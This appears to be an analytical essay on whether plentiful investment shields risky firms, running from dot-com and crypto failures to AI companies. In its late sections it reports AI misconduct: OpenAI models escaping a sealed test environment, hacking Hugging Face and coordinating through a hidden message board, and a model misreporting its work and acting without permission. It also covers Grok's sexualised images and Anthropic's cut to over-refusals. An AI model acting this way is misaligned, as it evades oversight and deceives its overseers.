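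This was fairly normal for a new industry. On average, about 14% of the internet firms closed each year from 2000 to 2004, compared with 15% of US car makers in the 1900s and 19% of tyre makers between 1922 and 1931. Penicillin producers did better, at about 6%. The sample probably doesn't exaggerate survival much, because Goldfarb and colleagues found signs that it contained a larger share of weak firms than the industry as a whole. However, they counted 57 acquired firms as survivors.

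Datamation described a less favourable count of start-ups with outside funding. Of 1,842 companies that first raised money in 1999, 22% had already closed. The average for companies from the previous seven years was 15%, even though they had had longer to fail. Both findings can be true, because start-ups from the peak of the boom could fail more often than those from calmer years and still do no worse than the first car makers.

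Goldfarb and colleagues also found no measurable link between outside funding and survival, which matters more for the claim that abundant money keeps firms alive. Of the 138 firms that had raised at least $3 million, exactly half had closed, almost the same share as in the whole sample. One would expect the funded firms to do better, since investors try to choose good ones. Perhaps the money gave these firms more time, but the strategy that came with it made them spend faster. Investors may also have closed companies that were surviving but would never make them rich.

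### Why investors left good companies too

Goldfarb and colleagues explain the boom and bust with a model of herding. Each venture capitalist has some private evidence about whether a market suits a large company or a small one, and can see what other venture capitalists are funding but not yet the results. In the paper's example, after five large investments in a row, the next venture capitalist also makes a large investment, regardless of their own evidence. Investments after that provide no new information about the market, and the herd can remain wrong until the results arrive.

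The large companies then fail. Venture capitalists find out first and switch to smaller companies. Their investors see the failures but can't see the switch, so they withdraw just as the investments are improving. Something similar happened after internet companies reported disappointing results for Christmas 1999. New commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001, and stock-market listings of internet companies fell from 44 in one quarter to none a year later.

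A bust of this kind selects badly because it cuts off funding to companies with sensible strategies along with the rest. Investors who cannot tell a large bet from a small one are unlikely to know which companies test their products or protect their customers' data.

The herding model may also explain why so many firms survived. If entrepreneurs believed that the first large company would take the whole market, some would have chosen not to compete, leaving fewer rivals for the firms that did start. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that the high survival rate is the only direct evidence for this. The bust also left room for later attempts at the same business. The grocery company FreshDirect, for example, grew slowly from a single site in Queens, New York, according to strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*.

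### Privacy and security after the dot-com bust

Survival rates do not measure how companies treated their users. A few well-known cases suggest that the bust did little to improve privacy and in one respect made it worse, because a company that is going out of business has little reason to protect its reputation, and its customers' data may be one of the few things it can still sell. The online toy shop Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' personal information, which included details of their children. When it failed in 2000, it offered its customer list for sale to pay its creditors. The US Federal Trade Commission sued, and a subsidiary of Disney, which owned most of Toysmart, eventually paid to have the list destroyed.

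The advertising company DoubleClick recorded which web pages people visited, and planned to link those records to names and addresses from a database of shoppers. It shelved the plan on March 2, 2000, after public complaints and a federal inquiry. The technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index peaked eight days later, so the company changed course while capital was still plentiful. Its basic business of tracking people across websites was profitable enough to outlast the bust. Google bought DoubleClick in 2008 for $3.1 billion, and in 2016 dropped a promise to keep DoubleClick's browsing records separate from users' identities unless users agreed otherwise.

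Security did improve at some companies, but for other reasons. After computer worms disrupted many businesses in 2001, Microsoft stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months in early 2002 to look for security flaws. The worms had hurt its paying customers, and it could afford the delay. A California law also required companies, from 2003, to tell people when their data had been stolen, which made careless security easier to notice.

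These examples are too few to show how common bad practices were before and after the bust, but they suggest that a practice's survival depended more on its profitability than on the harm it did.

### Which token sales succeeded

The cryptocurrency boom of 2016 to 2018 let ventures raise money with even fewer checks. In an initial coin offering, a venture sells digital tokens to the public, often before it has a product. A token may give access to a future service or just be something to trade, and buyers usually get no say in how the venture is run.

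Howell, Niessner and Yermack (2018), in *Initial Coin Offerings*, studied more than 1,500 token sales that raised $12.9 billion in total, or about $8.6 million each on average. They counted a venture as successful if it avoided failure and added employees. Successful ventures tended to disclose more, commit credibly to the project and show other signs of quality. A founder can show commitment, for instance, by agreeing not to sell any tokens for several years. They also used an instrumental variable to separate cause from effect, and found that listing a token on an exchange led to more hiring.

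So the market selected for openness to some extent even in a lightly regulated boom, which counts against the third premise. But disclosure may not have caused the success, because founders with a real product have more to disclose. Employment is also a poor measure of harm, since a venture could hire 50 people and still leave everyone who bought its tokens with a loss.

Estimates of fraud vary too much to support a single figure. *Initial Coin Offerings* says many token sales were scams or jokes but gives no percentage. In 2018 the advisory firm Satis Group classed 78% of sales as scams, but it included projects that internet users had merely called scams. The Wall Street Journal examined documents from 1,450 sales the same year and found warning signs, such as copied text or invented executives, in 271 (19%). Neither percentage measures proven fraud. Satis Group estimated that the scams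 attracted only about 11% of the money, so buyers were at least somewhat selective.

### What FTX's investors checked

The crash of 2018 did not prevent a much larger fraud in the next boom. Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. FTX raised more than $1.8 billion from investors, according to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2022). The investors included the venture firm Sequoia Capital, SoftBank's Vision Fund, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and Singapore's state investment company, Temasek (Euromoney, *Temasek bares its soul on FTX failure*).

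Temasek invested $275 million in FTX and later published an unusually detailed account of its checks, *FTX Statement and FAQs* (2022). The checks took about eight months, and Temasek skipped a funding round in July 2021 because it had not finished them. It read audited accounts that showed a profit, hired outside lawyers, reviewed FTX's cybersecurity, and interviewed employees and other investors. It also asked whether FTX gave Alameda special treatment, and received contractually binding assurances in reply.

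This is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors stop checking companies during a boom. But Temasek wrote its account to defend itself after losing the whole investment. It also explained why it had not checked more thoroughly, arguing that nobody with a stake of 1% to 1.5% in a company does the checks that a controlling shareholder would. The investment was only 0.09% of Temasek's portfolio and did not come with a board seat.

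A company can go unchecked when each investor's stake is small, even if the investors have plenty of money between them. Suppose a full investigation of FTX would have cost $5 million, and each investor thought it had a 1% chance of uncovering a fraud in time to save everyone's money. The investigation would have been worth $18 million to all the investors together, but only $2.75 million to Temasek, so no investor of Temasek's size would have paid for it alone. It would have been worth even more to FTX's customers, who had much more at stake.

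### How customers' money was used

Customers believed that FTX was holding their deposits. FTX co-founder Gary Wang testified at trial that he and Bankman-Fried had written exceptions into the company's software that let Alameda withdraw almost without limit, on a credit line of $65 billion. Some deposits went straight into Alameda's bank account. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Second Circuit, 2026), Bankman-Fried used the money to make investments, cover Alameda's losses, buy property and fund political donations, while assuring the public that deposits were safe.

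In Kornai's terms, Alameda had a very soft budget constraint, and FTX's customers were unknowingly paying for it. FTX could also afford to be careful but did not spend its money that way. Bankman-Fried testified that his biggest mistake was not having a risk management team or a chief risk officer.

Rising interest rates and falling cryptocurrency prices ended the arrangement. In late 2021 Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion. By June 2022 the difference had shrunk to about $10 billion, and Alameda's lenders began asking for their money back. Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' deposits and had her send one lender a false balance sheet. On November 2 a news site published a version of Alameda's real balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them, and it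 filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

### Exposure by prices, punishment by law

The fall in prices exposed the fraud, with help from a leak and a news site, but every company that held cryptocurrency lost money, whether it was honest or not. If prices had recovered in the summer of 2022, Alameda might have been able to put the deposits back, and customers might never have learned that the money was missing.

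The courts, by contrast, punished the conduct. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) puts the sum he stole at $8 billion. On appeal he argued that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually have got their money back. The Second Circuit rejected this in June 2026, agreeing with the trial court that he defrauded customers the moment he moved their money, whatever he hoped to do later. His guilt therefore did not depend on the price of cryptocurrency, even though the discovery of his fraud did. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week as the ruling, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

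Exposing fraud without punishing it had already proved a weak deterrent. The Canadian exchange Quadriga collapsed in early 2019, after the previous crash and the reported death of its founder. The Ontario Securities Commission later found that most of the missing money was customers' deposits he had gambled away. FTX opened a few months after Quadriga collapsed and did much the same on a far larger scale. It is too early to know whether the 25-year sentence for FTX's founder will be a stronger deterrent in the next boom.

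### How AI differs

| | Dot-com companies | Cryptocurrency | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the harm | Investors and staff; people whose data companies collected | Token buyers, exchange customers and investors | Users and outsiders, as well as investors if the boom ends |
| How soon it showed | Losses within a year or two; harm to privacy slowly, if at all | Often only when prices fell, after about three years at FTX | False answers quickly; other harms late or without warning |
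| Who supplied the money | Venture funds, then the public through the stock market | Token buyers, venture funds and large institutions | Venture funds, cloud and chip companies, and lenders |
| Whether firms expected a rescue | Little sign of it; Webvan looked for a buyer and found none | Little sign of government help; customers' deposits propped up Alameda | Disputed, but suppliers and governments have reasons to help |
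| What ended the practice | Lack of money ended loss-making growth, while tracking continued | Withdrawals stopped FTX, and the courts punished its founder | No bust has tested it yet |

AI companies resemble Webvan less than they did in 2025, because customers now cover much more of the costs, at least at Anthropic. If investors left, the leading companies could probably shrink and survive, which makes a bust less useful as a remedy for risky practices. It would close start-ups with few customers first, while a company with hundreds of millions of users could keep any harmful practice that paid for itself, as DoubleClick did.

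The law also offers less protection against risky AI practices than against crypto fraud. Stealing customers' deposits was already a crime, so prosecutors needed no new rules to convict Bankman-Fried. Releasing an AI model after a week of testing is usually legal, so if a fall in share prices exposed such a practice, there might be nothing to prosecute.

Both earlier busts also came early enough for some of the damage to be repaired. FTX's administrators recovered enough to start repaying customers, with interest, at November 2022 cryptocurrency prices. Part of the money came from selling a stake in the AI company Anthropic, which FTX had bought for $500 million, for about $1.3 billion. Customers still missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices, but money can at least replace a lost deposit.

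Some harms from AI would be impossible to reverse this way. If a company publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, copies will keep working after the company closes. If an AI system helped someone release a deadly virus, or escaped human control, the developer's bankruptcy would come too late to prevent the harm.

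## How funding responded to AI companies' safety failures and delays

AI has not yet had a bust like those of 2000 and 2022, but some AI companies have harmed people while money was plentiful, and others have held products back. Investors kept funding the companies that did harm, as would be expected if abundant capital protects risky practices. Rich companies were also able to delay products, as would be expected if wealth makes firms careful. However, investors usually had other reasons for their decisions.

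### xAI and Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies publicly to users of X, Musk's social network. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect statements, and on July 8 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI deleted posts, apologised and removed the instruction. About a week before the posts, xAI had raised $10 billion, half of it by borrowing. Within days of the posts, the US Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, like those it gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and newspapers reported that Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, was investing $2 billion in xAI.

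A more serious failure followed at the end of the year. Users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs others had posted, including photographs of minors, and Grok published the results. Gizmodo reported that the problem appeared far larger on Grok than on other AI tools. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The victims had not chosen to use Grok, so they could not punish xAI by cancelling a subscription.

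xAI announced on January 6, 2026, in the middle of the scandal, that it had raised $20 billion. Its target had been $15 billion, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *xAI Raises $20 Billion Series E*, and the investors included Fidelity, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Nvidia. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI*, pointed out that the company still hadn't dealt with Grok's problems. Investors in a round of that size usually agree on the terms weeks ahead, so most had probably committed themselves before the images spread. There is no sign that any of them asked for a delay or a lower price.

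Governments reacted faster than investors. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. California's attorney general opened another on January 14, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). X first limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying users, then announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

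In February SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares, valuing xAI at $250 billion. Investors in January had reportedly valued it at about $230 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so the higher price is poor evidence of what independent investors thought. The merger let SpaceX's rocket and satellite business pay for xAI's losses, but it also meant that people harmed by Grok could sue a richer company.

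Oregon and Virginia did not sue SpaceX and related companies until November 23, ten months after the scandal (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). Oregon accuses them of misrepresenting Grok's safety features and hiding known risks. The company replied that abusers had deliberately got around its safeguards and that it had promptly tightened them (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). New Mexico then sued Musk personally as well as his companies, alleging that they had ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*).

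Oregon's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation. If a court found 10,000 wilful violations, the maximum penalty would be $250 million, or 0.1% of what SpaceX paid for xAI. A court order restricting what Grok can do might cost the company more.

### Character.AI

Investors in Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, got their money back before the company faced its first lawsuit over a child's death. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself in February 2024. In August, the company signed a licensing and hiring deal with Google that repaid the investors. Setzer's mother sued in October, and other families sued later.

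Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that bought out Character.AI's investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, two and a half times its March 2023 valuation. The investors left with a profit before the public knew of the harm, so Google was not rescuing a company in legal trouble, and the investors did not stay with one.

In general, investors are a weak source of discipline when they can sell before victims sue. Suppose a venture fund sells its shares after two years and the victims sue after three. The fund loses money only if the buyer foresees the claims and offers less for the shares, which is unlikely for a kind of harm that has never reached a court. A licensing deal also usually leaves the old company responsible for its past conduct, although in this case the families sued Google too.

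A judge let the first lawsuit against Character.AI proceed in May 2025. The lawsuits led the company to stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms. Character.AI's original investors had exited more than a year earlier.

### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), comes closest to the market selection that the claim describes, because it lost its funding after an accident. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars and accused the company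 of leaving the dragging out of its account of the accident. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

Cruise paid $112,500 to a state regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. These payments total about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise since 2016. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could not run its main business without them. An AI company needs no permit to offer a chatbot, so xAI could keep selling Grok in California while the state investigated it.

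GM also kept funding Cruise after the accident. It put in another $850 million in June 2024 and stopped paying for robotaxis only in December, 14 months after the accident. It cited the time and money that expansion would take and the growing competition. The accident made both problems worse by setting Cruise back a year. But GM also expected to save more than $1 billion a year, which it could spend on its ordinary car business, so it might have stopped even without the accident.

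Much of that competition came from Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009. Google and Alphabet were its only funders for over a decade, until outside investors joined in 2020. Waymo opened its service in one city after another, and in early 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. By its own figures, its cars had been in about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

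Waymo shows that investors with plenty of money will fund a slow, careful company when care is part of the product. Passengers and regulators can see crashes, and a robotaxi company can lose its permits after one bad accident. Waymo and Cruise both had rich parent companies, so the amount of money does not explain why Waymo did better. Waymo's investors also did not insist on a spotless record. One of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries, and federal officials were investigating when Waymo announced the funding round ten days later.

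### Employees' shares and the OpenAI board

In 2023 OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit whose directors had a duty to its mission, not to investors. This structure was supposed to let them put safety ahead of profit. On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

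Investors could not vote to overrule the board, but they had influence over the staff. The venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier in the year. Altman's removal put that sale in doubt, which gave employees who expected to sell shares a financial reason to want him back. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board resigned.

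Abundant capital therefore gave the staff a share sale that they could lose if Altman stayed away, and jobs to go to at Microsoft if the board refused to give in. If investors had been short of money, there might have been no share sale, and Microsoft would have found it harder to promise hundreds of new jobs.

However, the employees also had other motives, including loyalty to Altman and anger that the board would not explain itself. It is doubtful that the dispute was about safety, since a law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The case shows how financial interests can override a board with full legal control, but it does not show that they overrode a decision to be more cautious.

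### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was too good at breaking into computer systems. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic instead gave about 40 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, access to find and repair flaws in important software. It added around 150 more in June. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 critical flaws, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. Later that month Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards.

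By restricting the release, Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of the model, though it could keep selling its older Claude models. Its revenue was running at $30 billion a year in April. If a general release would have added 10% to that, the restriction cost Anthropic about $500 million, less than 2% of the $30 billion it had raised from investors in February.

The true cost may have been even lower. Richard Whaling, a security researcher quoted in the same Fortune article, thought Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to offer such a large model to everybody. If so, Anthropic could not have served the customers it turned away.

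Investors did not punish Anthropic for restricting the model. *Anthropic confidentially files S-1 with SEC* reports that they invested another $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. The valuation in February was $380 billion. Investors may have welcomed the restriction, since a model too dangerous to sell is evidence that the company can build very capable models. But the valuation rose mostly because Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast, so the increase doesn't show what investors thought of the restriction.

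A company with one product and two months of cash could hardly have made the same choice, but it probably could not have trained a model like Mythos either. Funding made possible both the danger and the means to contain it. Anthropic also warned that competitors might release similar models without such precautions within six to twelve months, which would limit how long its restraint could protect anyone.

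### OpenAI's shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI staff later explained that AI agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that no employee knew about. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI responded by pausing training for two weeks and expanding its monitoring.

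That month the company also slowed the release of another model, Astra, because it could not rule out a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September. On September 28 it cancelled the October launch of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had or hadn't done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes went ahead using outside tools when this might be unsafe (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said models should be safe inside the company as well as when it ships them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

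These faults would also have annoyed paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid them. The fear of losing staff gave its chief executive another reason to slow down. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more of its researchers would have left without the August pause. In 2023, the threat of a staff walkout had forced the board to reinstate the same chief executive.

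The effect on OpenAI's funding is hard to detect. In mid-September, before the cancellation, investors offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina (2026), *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). OpenAI then sought $1.4 trillion but settled for $1.25 trillion, and investors paid in the first $11 billion in November (Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The final valuation was slightly above what investors had offered before they knew about the cancellation.

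Investors who held back had other complaints. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that they disliked OpenAI's opaque accounts and rapid spending. In September the company had told them that its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it gave a month before. Fear of stricter regulation had also pushed down AI shares in general, which hurts careful and careless companies alike. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a lawsuit that eight state attorneys general filed in October over harm to minors, but the reported complaints did not include it.

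OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the company went without a new flagship for perhaps a month or two. If GPT-6.1 would have raised revenue by 5%, two months without it cost about $400 million. That equals about three days of operating losses at the rate of OpenAI's latest quarter, when it lost $13.5 billion. The delay could have cost much more if large customers had switched permanently to a competitor.

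A company that lost money at the same rate and had only $10 billion would have run out in a little over two months. Its managers would have found it very hard to cancel a launch that new investors were waiting for. 新智元's *踩刹车，但OpenAI要再融2000亿* (2026) reports that OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March and that Altman said he wanted to make such decisions without the pressure that a listed company faces. To that extent, abundant private capital made caution easier. But OpenAI was also selling GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old. A much poorer company could also have cancelled a new product if it had a good existing one and could cover its running costs.

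### What customers and competitors did with OpenAI's caution

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In early September both companies released new models, and OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work. But Anthropic, responding to complaints that its models refused too much, promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

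This complicates the third premise, that customer signals push companies toward safety. Customers notice immediately when a question is refused, but they may never notice that an attack was prevented. If investors' money lets a company ignore some complaints about refusals, the weaker customer signal could make its products safer. However, some of Anthropic's earlier refusals were presumably mistakes, and correcting them need not have made anyone less safe.

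Anthropic then went public, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus had warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Buying the shares despite this warning is understandable, because investors, like the firms in race models, could not escape such a disaster by staying out. Share prices can reflect the risk of a lawsuit or a lost customer much better than the risk of a catastrophe.

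### Safety grades and money

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies about twice a year. For the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, so they could consider the restriction of Mythos but not OpenAI's pause or its cancelled model.

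| Company | Grade in December 2025 | Grade in July 2026 | Score in July 2026 | A recent source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | $65 billion from investors, May 2026 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | $122 billion from investors, March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Alphabet's profits |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Its own profits |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | About $0.6 billion from a share listing, January 2026 |
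| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | Alibaba's profits |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | $20 billion from investors, January 2026 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | A Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | €1.7 billion from investors, September 2025 |

The two companies that raised the most money have the best grades, and two of the three that received failing grades have had far less money. This fits the rival account, but the index partly measures things that are easier for large companies. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much information a company shares, and a company with thousands of employees can assign some of its staff to write reports. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, meaning protection against disasters that threaten humanity.

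xAI is the exception. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A company that has just raised $20 billion can easily pay for one, so xAI's grade reflects its priorities more than its means. Within companies, too, grades did not rise with funding. OpenAI and xAI both slipped in a half-year when they raised enormous sums, although DeepSeek also slipped without any such round.

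The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if their AI systems became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. None of the four is short of money, so the race models explain these changes better than a financing constraint does.

### Limits of the evidence

These companies are in the news because they are large or because something went badly wrong. A small AI start-up that quietly closed after its chatbot gave dangerous advice would be missing from these cases, and so would start-ups that tested carefully and ran out of money. The cases therefore show that some very well-known careless companies kept raising money, but not how often investors abandon such companies.

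Investors also want to own the companies with the most capable models. Those companies can do the most harm, and they have the most dangerous products to hold back. They would therefore raise large rounds after both failures and delays, even if no investor had thought about safety.

Nobody can observe what the same companies would have done with less money. xAI might have survived a funding shortage on Musk's fortune. With less to spend, OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra out of desperation, or never built it.

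Researchers could better test whether abundant capital protects careless companies by collecting every reported AI incident at a private company and recording when the company next raised money and at what price. They could then compare these results with those of similar companies that had no incident. If an incident delayed the next funding round by six months in 2023, when money was tighter, and by one month in 2026, that would directly support the claim. If the delay was the same in both years, or there was none in either, abundant capital would not be protecting careless companies.
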